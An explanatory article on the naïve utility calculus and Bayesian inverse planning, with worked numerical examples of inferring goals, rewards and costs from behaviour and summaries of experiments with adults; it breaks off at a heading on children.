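# Inferring goals from behaviour with a utility calculus, and why learning machines struggled with tasks built from sub-goals

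## Goals, rewards, costs and plans

People constantly work out what others want by watching what they do. Since about 2005, a group of cognitive scientists, many of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), have described this ability as a kind of calculation. They propose that an observer assumes other people weigh what an outcome is worth against what it takes to get it, and then reasons back from their behaviour to their goals and preferences. Psychologists call this the naïve utility calculus, where "naïve" means only that people use it without training. Some of the same researchers also held that machines lacked anything comparable, and that this was one reason learning programs did badly at tasks that call for planning.

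### An apple, a banana and a long walk

A woman in a kitchen wants something to eat. An apple is within arm's reach, and a banana is on a table at the far end of the room. She walks past the apple to get the banana. Almost anyone watching would conclude that she prefers bananas, probably by a fair margin, since choosing the apple would have saved her the walk.

The woman is an agent, which means anything that chooses actions; an animated figure, a robot or a computer program can be one too. Her goal is the state of the world that she acts to bring about, in this case having the banana. The reward is how much that state is worth to her, and the cost is what her actions take from her, such as effort, time or risk. Utility is reward minus cost:

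U = R − C

The utility calculus is the assumption that agents maximise utility, which observers use to infer rewards and costs from behaviour. Suppose reaching for the apple costs the woman 1 unit and fetching the banana costs 5. If she maximises utility and chooses the banana, then R(banana) − 5 must be greater than R(apple) − 1, so the banana must be worth more than 4 units more to her than the apple. If she had taken the apple, an observer would have learned much less. She might prefer apples, like the two fruits equally, or even prefer bananas by 2 or 3 units, which is not enough to justify the extra effort. Liu, in *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants*, uses this reverse case to show that cost and reward are separate causes of an action, and that a choice alone does not reveal which was decisive.

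*The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) gave the theory its name and its fullest statement. It also adds several complications. Costs and rewards vary from person to person, so the same walk is harder for someone with a bad knee. Agents act on the utility they expect, which may differ from what they get, so a person who has never tasted a kiwano may choose one and regret it. A single action can also have more than one explanation in terms of cost and reward. The woman may enjoy stretching her legs, which would make the walk part of the reward. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues propose that people start by assuming that actions are costly and outcomes are rewarding, and consider other explanations when that one fails.

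They also stress that the calculus is a theory of how people think others decide, not how others actually decide. Economists have long known that utility theory predicts real choices badly in many settings. But a rough theory can still work well enough in a kitchen, much as people's everyday ideas about physics help them catch a ball.

### One model, two uses

Anyone who knows that the woman wants the banana, and knows the layout of the room, can predict roughly what she will do. This is forward planning, working out which actions serve a given goal. Inverse planning uses the same theory of behaviour to infer which goal best explains the actions. For each possible goal, the observer works out what a planner with that goal would have done and compares that with what the agent did.

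Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare inferring goals to vision. Computer graphics turns a scene into an image, while the visual system has to recover the scene from the image, even though many different scenes could have produced it. Similarly, different goals can produce the same action. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, give the example of a friend who pours water from a bottle into a cup. She may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup down or measure the water, and the pouring alone doesn't show which. The observer has to make further assumptions, and the conclusion is only as reliable as those assumptions.

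Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, states exactly how assumptions and evidence combine. In words, the probability of a goal after seeing some actions is proportional to how probable those actions would be if the agent had that goal, multiplied by how probable the goal was beforehand. In symbols:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

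The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing by the total over all the goals makes the probabilities add up to 1. The term on the left is the posterior. The terms on the right are the likelihood, which comes from forward planning, and the prior, which is what the observer believed before the agent moved.

When the woman has just passed the apple but not yet reached the banana, an observer might assume that someone who wants the banana would walk that way 80% of the time, and someone who wants the apple only 5% of the time, through absent-mindedness. If both goals seemed equally likely at the start, the posterior probability that she wants the banana is 0.8 × 0.5 divided by (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5), or about 94%. If the observer knows that she rarely eats bananas and starts at 10%, the same steps raise the probability only to 64%. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues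 use the same rule to infer the sizes of the costs and rewards.

The 5% matters because a model that assumed perfect planners would rule out a goal for good after a single odd step. Baker and colleagues therefore let the agent pick the best action only most of the time. The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably it does so, from erratically when β is low to nearly always when β is high.

### States, policies and learning from reward

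Fetching a banana takes many steps, and each of them changes what the agent can do next. Researchers describe problems of this kind as Markov decision processes (MDPs). A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something the agent can do in it. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) gives the usual definition of an MDP as a list of five items ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩:

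- S, the set of possible states
- A, the set of actions
- p, the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- r, a number for the reward of taking a given action in a given state
- γ, a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1

"Markov" refers to the assumption behind p that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The description also assumes that the agent can observe the full state, as Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*. The problem is harder when the agent cannot, as in a card game where the opponent's cards are hidden.

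A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a policy from a state s is the total reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

Vπ(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

Here E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Planning in an MDP means looking for the policy with the highest value. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with golf. The state includes the hole, the score and the position of the ball, an action is a choice of club and shot, the probabilities reflect the uncertainty of difficult shots, and every shot has a cost of 1. There are only costs until the ball drops into the hole, so the best policy is the one with the fewest expected strokes.

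The utility calculus separates rewards from costs, which the single number r usually combines. In the simple version that Jara-Ettinger and colleagues set out, rewards attach to states and costs attach to actions. An observer who separates the two can predict what the woman will do tomorrow, when the banana is close by and the apple is across the room, but an observer who has only learned that she "goes to the far table" cannot.

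Many plans include sub-goals, intermediate states that an agent must reach before the goal. If the banana is on a high shelf, the woman has to fetch a stool first. In a goal-structured task, an agent can succeed only by reaching several sub-goals in a workable order. Work in a restaurant kitchen, another of Baker and colleagues' examples, involves many sub-goals because nearly every step has preconditions. One errand, such as fetching two eggs, may also serve two dishes.

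Planning of this kind assumes that the agent already knows how the world works. Reinforcement learning deals with the case where the agent doesn't know this and has to find a good policy by trial and error from a numerical reward signal. An older survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning*, divides the methods into two families. A model-free learner finds out which actions lead to reward without learning how the environment works. A model-based learner builds a world model, an internal description of how the environment changes when the agent acts, and uses it to derive a policy. The survey leaves open which is better. It regards the biggest problem for any such learner as credit assignment over time, the difficulty of telling whether an action was good when its effects are far in the future. Fetching the stool brings no reward by itself, so a program that is rewarded only when it holds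 the banana has to discover that the stool mattered.

The distinction between model-based and model-free learning also matters for understanding other agents. Baker and colleagues propose that people infer goals by using model-based planning in reverse. A purely model-free learner has no planning process to reverse. It may have excellent habits for getting its own rewards and still have no way to predict what an agent with a different goal would do in the same place.

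### From moving triangles to Bayes' rule

Psychologists observed that people see purpose in movement long before anyone modelled how they do so mathematically. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a door in it. They asked 34 of the students to write down what happened. Only one gave an almost entirely geometrical description, and even she ended by calling the large triangle "he". The rest saw living beings, mostly people, who fought, chased each other and got away. Heider and Simmel told a second group to treat the shapes as persons, and 35 of its 36 students described the large triangle as aggressive or something close to it. The shapes had no faces and made no gestures, so the impression of purpose had to come from the movements and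 the setting.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered an explanation of why such readings are useful. He examined the idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971) and set it out as a procedure in *True Believers* (1981). To predict what something will do, the predictor treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and expects it to act on those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett called this the intentional stance, to distinguish it from predicting behaviour from physics or from an object's design. It works on people nearly all the time, on most animals, and on a chess computer. Dennett also argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance really has beliefs. The utility calculus does not depend on that stronger thesis, which he said had persuaded few people.

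Dennett left rationality as an ideal that the observer adjusts to suit the case. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra defined it more narrowly in their work on infants. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) states their principle of rational action, that a goal explains an action if and only if the action appears to be the most justifiable way to reach that goal under the circumstances. The principle relates the action, the goal and the physical constraints, so a child can apply it before having any idea of what a belief is. In practice, "justifiable" came to mean efficient. Living things tend to save energy, so it is reasonable to assume that they act efficiently, and observers need this extra assumption to choose among the many possible goals of an action.

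Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, turned this into a program that could infer a figure's goal in a simple animated world and predict its path when the obstacles changed. Their 2009 model made numerical predictions that could be compared with people's judgments. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues then added an account of how agents select their goals. Efficiency explains why the woman takes the straight path to the banana, but explaining why she goes for it at all requires weighing reward against cost.

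### Tenenbaum's claim

Joshua Tenenbaum, a professor of brain and cognitive sciences at MIT, co-authored all three of these modelling papers. In 2017 he and his colleagues published a study in which 10-month-old infants appeared to judge how much an animated figure valued a goal from how hard the figure worked to reach it. In MIT News' *How badly do you want something?*, Tenenbaum said AI was "very far" from "anything like the common sense even of a 10-month-old". He hoped that if researchers could describe infants' intuitive theories "in engineering terms", they would have a basis for building machines with more human-like intelligence.

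The comparison describes the AI of 2017, and the field has changed greatly since. It also conflates three questions that need different kinds of evidence.

It is an open question whether people infer goals with a utility calculus. Csibra and Gergely discuss two rival mechanisms. An observer might rely on association, and expect a familiar action to lead to whatever it led to before. Or the observer might use simulation, and ask "what would I want if I were doing that?" In the kitchen example, all three mechanisms give the same answer. The answers can differ when the action is new, so that association doesn't help, or when the agent is too unlike the observer for simulation to work. Csibra and Gergely think that people may well use all three, so evidence for the calculus need not be evidence against the others.

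Machines also lagged behind people on tasks built from sub-goals, with the Atari game Frostbite as the best-known case. Why they lagged is a separate question about forward planning. An infant who can tell what a cartoon figure values has not shown that it could win a video game. A program that loses the game may lack a world model, a way of exploring or enough practice, none of which is a theory of other minds. Ordinary human players lost their lead on unfamiliar puzzle games during 2026, so the lag is now a historical finding, and researchers can ask which of these missing pieces made the difference.

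It is still an open question whether programmers can build the calculus into a machine, and whether they need to. Tenenbaum hoped that a good enough description of the infant's theory would give them something to build from. But his co-author Tomer Ullman told MIT News that nobody yet knew whether infants start with a blank slate, with a rudimentary understanding of goals and beliefs, or with the whole apparatus in place. If infants can learn the calculus from experience, a machine might also be able to, without anyone writing it in.

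## How the utility calculus computes a goal from behaviour

To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer needs a definition of utility, a rule for how agents choose, and a way to use that rule to reason back from an agent's choices to its goal. Liu, Ullman and colleagues express all three in two short equations and a choice rule in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, the study that Tenenbaum discussed in 2017.

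### The equations

The definition of utility is still reward minus cost, now with the action A and the goal state S written in:

U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

Agents in the model try to maximise U but don't always manage it. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues trace this to the agent's own estimates, which are slightly noisy, so that the agent sometimes mistakes a worse plan for the best one. They let the probability of a plan rise exponentially with its utility:

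P(plan) ∝ exp(β × U(plan))

Here exp is the exponential function and β is the rationality parameter. In the simplest case the agent has only two options. It can act, with utility R − C, or stay where it is, with utility 0. Dividing exp(β(R − C)) by the total for both options, which is exp(β(R − C)) + 1, gives the probability that it acts:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R − C)))

When reward and cost are equal, the agent acts 50% of the time. When the reward exceeds the cost by 1 unit, an agent with β = 2 acts 88% of the time, and an agent with β = 0.5 only 62%. The rule therefore assumes that agents make a mistake less often when it would lose them more utility. Hesitation is also informative, because, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues note, an agent that keeps going back and forth between two options probably values them about equally.

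The rule depends on β, R and C only through the product β(R − C). Doubling every reward and cost while halving β changes no prediction, so a value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of cost.

The last equation is Bayes' rule, applied to rewards and costs instead of goals:

P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | R, C) × P(R, C)

To get the likelihood, P(A | R, C), the observer runs the choice rule forwards for each possible pair of reward and cost to find how probable the observed action would have been. If several plans could have led to the same action, the observer adds their probabilities. The prior, P(R, C), might include the ideas that most people like sweets and that long walks are tiring. People could do this with a theory of how agents behave, or by using their own planning as if they were in the other person's place. The mathematics is compatible with both, as Baker and colleagues say of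 their version of the model.

### A worked example with barriers

Suppose an animated figure heads for two targets, A and B, on separate occasions, and meets a barrier each time. To reach A, it jumps a barrier of cost 1 but turns back from one of cost 2. To reach B, it jumps a barrier of cost 2 but turns back from one of cost 3. Liu and colleagues used this pattern in their films, with low, medium and high barriers, but the numbers here are illustrative. The observer knows the costs and uses β = 2. Before the film starts, the observer thinks that each target is equally likely to be worth 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, and that the two values are independent.

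If A is worth 1.5, the figure accepts a cost of 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is 0.731. It accepts a cost of 2 with probability 0.269, so it refuses that cost with probability 0.731. The probability that it does both is 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534. The same steps for every other value give this table:

| Reward | A: accepts 1, refuses 2 | Posterior for A | B: accepts 2, refuses 3 | Posterior for B |
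|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.269 × 0.953 = 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.047 × 0.993 = 0.047 | 0.043 |
| 1.5 | 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534 | 0.489 | 0.269 × 0.953 = 0.256 | 0.234 |
| 2.5 | 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.731 × 0.731 = 0.534 | 0.489 |
| 3.5 | 0.993 × 0.047 = 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.953 × 0.269 = 0.256 | 0.234 |

Because the priors are equal, each posterior is the likelihood divided by its column total, 1.094. The most probable value is 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, but neither is certain.

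The observer finds the probability that B is worth more than A by working out how likely this is for each possible value of A. The probability is 0.957 if A is worth 0.5, 0.723 if A is worth 1.5, and 0.234 if A is worth 2.5. Weighting these by the posterior for A and adding the results gives 0.234 × 0.957 + 0.489 × 0.723 + 0.234 × 0.234, or about 0.63. By the same method, the probability that A is worth more is 0.12, and the probability that the two are worth the same is 0.25. Before the film, these probabilities were 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, so the four decisions shifted probability from A being worth more to B being worth more and barely changed the probability of a tie.

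The refusals matter a good deal. An observer who saw only the two successful jumps would put the probability that B is worth more at 0.45, and the probability that A is worth more at 0.23. A figure that jumps a low barrier for A might value A very highly, and only the refusal at cost 2 makes that unlikely. In general, as Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe, accepting a high cost shows that the reward is large and refusing a low cost shows that it is small, while accepting a low cost or refusing a high one leaves most possibilities open.

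The observer can also use the posterior to predict where the figure will go if it later stands between the two targets with no barrier in either direction. The observer works out the chance that the figure goes to B for each pair of values, then averages those chances, weighting each pair by its posterior probability. The result is about 72%, which is higher than 63% because the figure would also go to B half the time if the targets were worth the same.

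These inferences weaken when the observer expects a more erratic agent, because the observer then attributes much of the same behaviour to chance. With β = 0.5, the probability that A is worth 1.5 falls from 0.489 to 0.272, barely above the prior of 0.25. The probability that B is worth more than A drops to 0.41, against 0.34 that A is worth more, and the predicted chance of going to B is 52%. A very high β leaves only one possible value for each target, 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, because a nearly perfect agent would never accept a cost above the reward or refuse one below it.

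### Why reward and cost need separate terms

The barrier example assumes that the observer knows the costs, but often the observer doesn't. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, imagine a girl, Sally, who climbs over a wall to get a cookie. She may love cookies so much that a hard climb is worth it, or she may find the wall so easy that a mediocre cookie is enough. In the choice rule, a reward of 3.5 with a cost of 2.5 produces the same behaviour as a reward of 1.5 with a cost of 0.5, because both give a utility of 1. With β = 2, she climbs 88% of the time in either case.

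As with the apple and the banana, the difference shows once the situation changes. If somebody opens a gate in the wall, the utility rises from 1 to 3.5 for the Sally who loves cookies, but only from 1 to 1.5 for the Sally who climbs well. If the prize behind the wall is replaced with something dull, the good climber may still fetch it.

An observer can separate the terms by using evidence about one of them. The 2014 paper does this with two puppets. Cookie Monster likes cookies better than crackers, and Grover likes both equally. One puppet cannot climb a tall box, and the observer has to find out which. When both treats are on a short box, each puppet takes the cookie. When the cookie is on the tall box and the cracker is on the short one, each puppet takes the cracker without trying to climb the tall box.

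Suppose that a cookie is worth 3 to Cookie Monster and a cracker 1, while both are worth 2 to Grover. The tall box adds a cost of 1 for a puppet that can climb and 5 for one that can't. With β = 2 again, Cookie Monster chooses the cracker only 12% of the time if he can climb, and almost always if he can't. Grover chooses it 88% of the time even if he can climb, because he likes the cookie no more than the cracker. The observed choices therefore have a probability of about 0.88 if Cookie Monster is the one who can't climb, and about 0.12 if Grover is. With equal priors, the observer should be 88% sure that Cookie Monster is the one who can't climb.

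By the same reasoning, an experimenter testing whether Cookie Monster can climb should put his favourite treat on the tall box. If the treat is on the short box, Cookie Monster will take it whether or not he can climb.

Earlier models of goal inference calculated the cost of an action from the environment, so they could not account for differences between people. The naïve utility calculus divides both costs and rewards into a part that everybody shares and a part that varies from person to person. Two cookies are better than one for nearly everyone, and a long walk is harder than a short one, but people differ in how much they like cookies and how easily they tire. After accounting for the shared part, an observer can treat the rest as evidence about the individual.

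Jara-Ettinger and colleagues illustrate this in their 2016 paper with an agent that crosses patches of blue and pink ground on its way to a target and can pick up an orange package, a white one or neither. A plan's utility is the total reward the agent collects minus the total cost of its steps. Their model infers from a single route that the agent finds blue ground easier to cross than pink and values the white package more than the orange one. *The Naïve Utility Calculus as a unified, quantitative framework for action understanding* (2020) extends the model to scenes with many objects and several episodes of action by distinguishing desires, goals and intentions. For example, someone may want both bread and stamps, decide that only the bread is worth a trip today, and then choose a route.

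### Following a path step by step

An observer can learn something from each of the many small choices that make up a route. The 2009 model of Baker and colleagues illustrates this with an agent on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with a wall and three marked goals. At each step the agent can stay put or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares. Staying put or moving straight costs 1, and moving diagonally costs √2, or about 1.41. The costs stop when the agent reaches its goal. The model has no graded rewards, so it can infer where an agent is heading but not how much the agent wants to get there.

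The program first treats each candidate goal as a separate decision process and solves it, which gives the expected cost of reaching that goal from every square. It then turns these costs into probabilities for each possible step:

P(step | square, goal) ∝ exp(−β × (cost of the step + expected cost from the next square to the goal))

Each time the agent moves, the program multiplies each goal's current probability by the probability of that step given the goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If a step makes the journey to a goal D units longer than the best available step would, its probability given that goal is exp(−βD) times that of the best step. Longer detours are therefore stronger evidence against a goal.

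In many of the scenes, a wall rises from the bottom edge of the grid, sometimes with a gap in it. The agent starts on the left, with goal A in the upper right corner and goal B in the lower right. Suppose the trip to A costs 12 around the wall and 13 through the gap, the trip to B costs 14 around and 11 through, and β is 1. The agent goes around. An agent bound for A would do that 73% of the time, and one bound for B only 5% of the time, so with equal priors the probability of A rises to 94%. The inference depends on which routes are available, because without a gap both kinds of agent have to go around, and the same movement is no evidence for either goal.

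Now the agent comes round the end of the wall and turns down towards B. Baker and colleagues open their paper with a similar puzzle, in which a woman walking down the street suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards the place she always meant to reach. She may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and set off for somewhere else. The paper has a model for each explanation.

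The simplest model assumes the agent has one fixed goal, so it can treat a detour only as noise. Suppose that turning down, rather than going on, adds 2 units to the journey to A and saves 2 units on the journey to B. The turn then has a probability of 12% if the goal is A and 88% if it is B. This is strong evidence for B, but the route around the wall was even stronger evidence for A, so the model still gives A a probability of 68%. If the agent often makes detours, the model can fit its path only with a low β, which makes every other step less informative too.

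Another version gives the agent a small chance of changing its goal after each step. The program therefore shifts some of each goal's probability to the other goals before it accounts for the turn. If the chance of switching between A and B is 25%, this shift alone lowers the probability of A from 94% to 72%. The turn then raises the probability of B to 74%. Earlier evidence still counts, but it loses weight with each step, at a rate set by the chance of a change. If that chance is zero, this version is the same as the fixed-goal model.

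The model for errands allows a sub-goal on the way to the final goal. Sub-goals can fit any path perfectly, however crooked, if we assume the agent wanted to visit every square it passed through. Baker and colleagues rely on the prior to prevent this. It gives complicated goals a lower starting probability than simple ones, so a sub-goal has to explain enough of the path to outweigh that lower probability.

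A rough calculation shows how evidence for a sub-goal builds up over several trips. Suppose the agent has a sub-goal with probability 0.5, and it could be any of 136 squares, so each square has a prior of about 0.004. On one trip, the agent takes a 4-unit detour through a particular square. With β = 1, such a trip is about 0.018 times as likely for an agent without a sub-goal as for one that wanted to visit that square. Ignoring the neighbouring squares, which would explain the detour nearly as well, the probability that this square is the sub-goal is about 29%. If the agent then makes an equally large detour through the same square from a different starting point, the probability rises to about 96%. Most people would similarly infer that a colleague wanted to visit a market if he passed it on the way home from the office, from the doctor and from a meeting across town.

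Baker and colleagues suggest that the observer chooses which kind of model to use through another Bayesian inference, at a higher level, about which model best explains all the paths seen so far. In the scenes with walls and gaps, the version with changing goals gave the paths the highest probability, about 16,000 times as high as the version with sub-goals. In a set of scenes where agents often passed through the same midpoint from different starting places, the version with sub-goals gave the highest probability, by a much larger margin.

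### When the agent may be wrong about the world

All the agents so far know where everything is. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) dropped that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office to look for lunch. Three food trucks visit the campus (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks around the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

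Most observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food, although there is no Mexican truck in the scene. A model in which goals are places on the map cannot reach that conclusion. The 2017 model can, because its agent plans with what it believes and not with what is actually there. For a single action, the inversion now has more parts:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

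A percept is what the agent sees, which in this model is everything in its line of sight in any direction. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief from the percept, then plans using the new belief. Each step subtracts a small fixed amount from the agent's utility, and each truck has its own reward. The choice rule with β is the same as before. The agent's problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, meaning a Markov decision process where the agent sees only part of the state. Solving one exactly usually takes too much computation, and Baker and colleagues used approximate methods even for these small scenes.

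The walk back is the easiest part to interpret. From the corner, the student could have gone on to the Lebanese truck, but he turned back to the Korean one. If the way back was longer, he probably prefers Korean food to Lebanese food by at least enough to make up for the extra steps. The walk out depends on both what he believed and what he wanted. Suppose looking around the corner lowers his utility by 2 units compared with stopping at the Korean truck, whatever he finds there. The trip makes sense if the probability that the Mexican truck is there, multiplied by how much more he likes it than the Korean one, is more than 2. He must therefore like Mexican food more than 4 units better if he thought the chance was 50%, and more than 20 units better if he thought it was 10%. The observer cannot determine either number alone, but learning about one narrows down the other.

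Baker and colleagues also built versions of the model with one part missing, which show what that part does. One version assumes that the agent always knows the true state of the world. Under that assumption, the student's trip can only be a mistake, since he would have known that the Mexican truck was not there. In another version, walking does not reduce the agent's utility. The student would then look around the corner even if he thought he was very unlikely to find anything, so his trip is no longer evidence that he expected to.

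The same calculation can infer facts about the world that the observer cannot see. In a variation of the task, an agent likes food cart A best, then B, then C, and each cart stands in one of three places. A and B may be open or closed, and C is always open. The 6 arrangements of the carts and 4 combinations of open and closed give 24 possible worlds. The observer sees the agent's path but none of the carts. The agent starts within sight of the north spot, walks until it can see the west spot, then turns around and eats at the north spot. The best explanation is that B is in the north and A is in the west but closed. If the agent had found C in the west, it would have gone to look for A in the east. The model reaches this answer by computing how the agent would act in each of the 24 worlds and checking which worlds would have produced the observed path.

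### Simpler rules and revealed preference

An observer could also infer goals from cues, without considering how the agent plans. Baker and colleagues describe a cue-based approach as a direct link, learned by association, between what the observer sees and what the agent has in mind, such as "you want something because you reach for it". Cues take little computation and work in ordinary cases. If an agent walks straight to its goal, a rule based only on its latest heading gives the same answer as full inverse planning.

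The heading rule fails when earlier steps matter. Baker and colleagues show in the 2009 paper that the rule is a special case of the model with changing goals, with the chance of a change set to its maximum so that earlier steps have no effect. The agent that went around the wall despite the gap is an example. Just past the wall, its next few steps are equally good for A and B, so the heading rule gives a tie. The calculus still favours A, because an agent bound for B would have used the gap.

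Inferring a goal from frequency can mislead in a similar way. A man might buy lunch at stall A on nine days when stall B is shut, and at B on the one day when both are open and equally close. A rule based on how often he visits each stall would select A as his goal. The calculus selects B, because the nine visits to A show only that he preferred A to no lunch.

Distance is no better as a cue. Suppose he walks 400 metres along a flat road to one café and, on another day, climbs 150 metres of steep steps to a second. A rule based on the longest trip picks the first café. If the steps take more effort than the flat road, the calculus favours the second. The evidence for this is weak because he has turned nothing down, and the barrier example showed how much refusals strengthen the conclusion.

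Cue-based rules also need fitting to each new task. For their 2017 comparison, Baker and colleagues built a cue-based model with 10 adjustable weights for the food-truck task and 48 for the hidden-cart task. The planning model needed no new associations for the carts, because the same assumptions about seeing, believing and planning covered both tasks.

Economists have a stricter way of inferring preferences from behaviour. According to the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, someone who picks one thing when another was available has shown that she prefers the thing she picked. The theory needs no assumptions about what goes on in her head. It often gives the same answer as the calculus. In the example of the man with two lunch stalls, both give B, unlike the rule based on frequency.

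Economics and the utility calculus differ over what an option is. In the 2014 paper by Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, a puppet called Ernie takes a banana over a slice of watermelon when both are on a short box, but takes the watermelon when the banana is on a tall box. His choices are inconsistent if the options are fruits, but consistent if, as an economist would say, the options are packages such as "banana after a hard climb". However, a ranking of packages doesn't show separately how much Ernie likes bananas, so it can't predict what he would do if the banana were on a box of medium height. The calculus treats each package as a reward minus a cost. If the tall box adds 2 units of cost compared with the short one, and the priors and β are the same as in the barrier example, the probability is 0.59 that Ernie likes bananas more and 0.07 that he likes watermelon more. The observer can then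 predict his choice at any height.

In the barrier example, revealed preference shows that the figure prefers B to A when both are behind the barrier of cost 2, because it would rather jump the barrier for B than stay put, and would rather stay put than jump it for A. To conclude that the figure would also prefer B with no barrier, the observer has to assume that the barrier takes away the same amount from both options. Separating reward from cost provides that assumption. Revealed preference theory in its basic form also doesn't allow for mistakes, so it treats as certain a conclusion to which the calculus gives a probability of 63%.

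The disagreement is clearest in the case of Cookie Monster and Grover. The two puppets make exactly the same choices, so their choices alone reveal the same preferences. Under the calculus, an observer combines those choices with what they already know about the puppets' tastes, and infers that Cookie Monster is probably the one who can't climb.

### Where the options and costs come from

Every calculation above starts with a list of things the agent could have done and a price for each. In most studies the experimenter supplies both. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, regard this as a real limitation of standard tests of such models, because in everyday life observers have to work out for themselves what the alternatives were. They also add a kind of cost that has nothing to do with distance or effort. Some actions are awkward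 between people who don't know each other well:

cost = effort + discomfort, where discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^k

Risk is how far an action exposes two people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and k sets how quickly closeness reduces the awkwardness. Suppose two people share a burrito and can either bite from the same end or fetch a knife. Biting takes no effort but has a risk of 4. Fetching the knife takes an effort of 2 and lowers the risk to 1. With k = 1 and an intimacy of 0.2, effort and awkwardness total 3.2 for the bite and 2.8 for the knife, so near-strangers would rather use the knife. At an intimacy of 0.9, the totals are 0.4 for the bite and 2.1 for the knife. If an observer considers only these two levels, thinks them equally likely and uses β = 2, seeing the pair bite from the same end raises the probability that they are close to 76%. If the knife is so far away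 that fetching it takes an effort of 6, the probability stays at about 50%, since almost anyone would bite.

Chen and colleagues find the alternatives with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text. The model is given a short story about two people and generates other things they could have done. A separate language-model step scores each action for how well it satisfies the desire, how much effort it takes and how much risk it carries. The utility calculation and the Bayesian inversion then run on this short list, much as they did for the figure at the barriers.

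## What experiments show about people's use of the calculus

### Adults' graded judgments

The burrito story is one of 32 that Chen and colleagues used to test their model on 1,554 adults in six experiments. Half are about sharing food, and the rest are about other ways of being exposed to someone, such as sharing a chapstick, sleeping under one blanket or comparing salaries. Participants rated how much the pair wanted something, or how close the two were, then read what the pair did and gave a second rating. The researchers compared the change in the ratings with the change in the model's estimates.

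Participants interpreted the same action differently depending on the circumstances, as the model predicts. Those who knew how close the pair were saw sharing as stronger evidence of a craving when the two were on formal terms, and refusing to share as stronger evidence of indifference to the food when they were intimate. Those who knew how much the pair wanted the food saw biting from the same burrito as a sign of closeness, but a weaker one if the two were very hungry or a knife was hard to get. When a story omitted the knife's location, participants who read that a formal pair had bitten from the same burrito tended to guess that the knife was far away.

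The model's average answers correlated with people's at 0.991 in the food experiments where participants knew the relationship, 0.987 in those where they had to infer it, and 0.988 for the stories without food. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The noise ceiling, an estimate of how well any model could do, was about 0.997, based on splitting the participants into halves. A version of the model that left out awkwardness reproduced the ordinary effects of effort but gave nearly the same answers for near-strangers as for couples. A version that included only awkwardness got the direction of the judgments about closeness right but missed how they depended on hunger and on the distance to the knife.

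These correlations are between averages over many participants and stories, so they could hide individuals who use simpler rules. Chen and colleagues also fitted the model's weights to participants' own answers. To guard against overfitting, they predicted the answers for each story using weights fitted to the other stories. Weights fitted to the food stories alone still predicted the other judgments with a correlation of 0.977.

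Baker and colleagues had already compared their 2009 and 2017 models with adults' ratings of figures moving on a grid, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues did the same with a model of costs and rewards in 2020. All three models followed the average ratings closely, but no single version of the 2009 model fitted every experiment best, and the 2017 model matched ratings of what the hungry student wanted better than ratings of what he had believed. Chen and colleagues' simplified model, which leaves out awkwardness, has the same reward and effort terms as these earlier models, so its failure with near-strangers and couples suggests that they are incomplete too.

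People might reason more carefully when a researcher asks them for ratings. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, instead studied how people use the goals they infer. Participants played a game in which a treasure chest may stand behind a coloured barrier, and only one of several wizards holds the amulet that opens it. On each turn, the player either moves or watches another figure move, and that figure usually knows which wizard to visit. Watching helps only if the other figure's route is likely to reveal something useful soon enough.

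Across four experiments, a model that inferred the other figure's goal and weighed the value of watching against its cost predicted how long people watched, with correlations from 0.90 to 0.95. In the first experiment, the full model's correlation was 0.94. It fell to 0.66 without the reasoning about the other figure's mind and to 0.06 without the weighing of costs. The second drop came partly from maps where the player started close to the wizards. People hardly watched on these maps, but the version without costs predicted that they would keep watching.

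### Children, puppets and trenches

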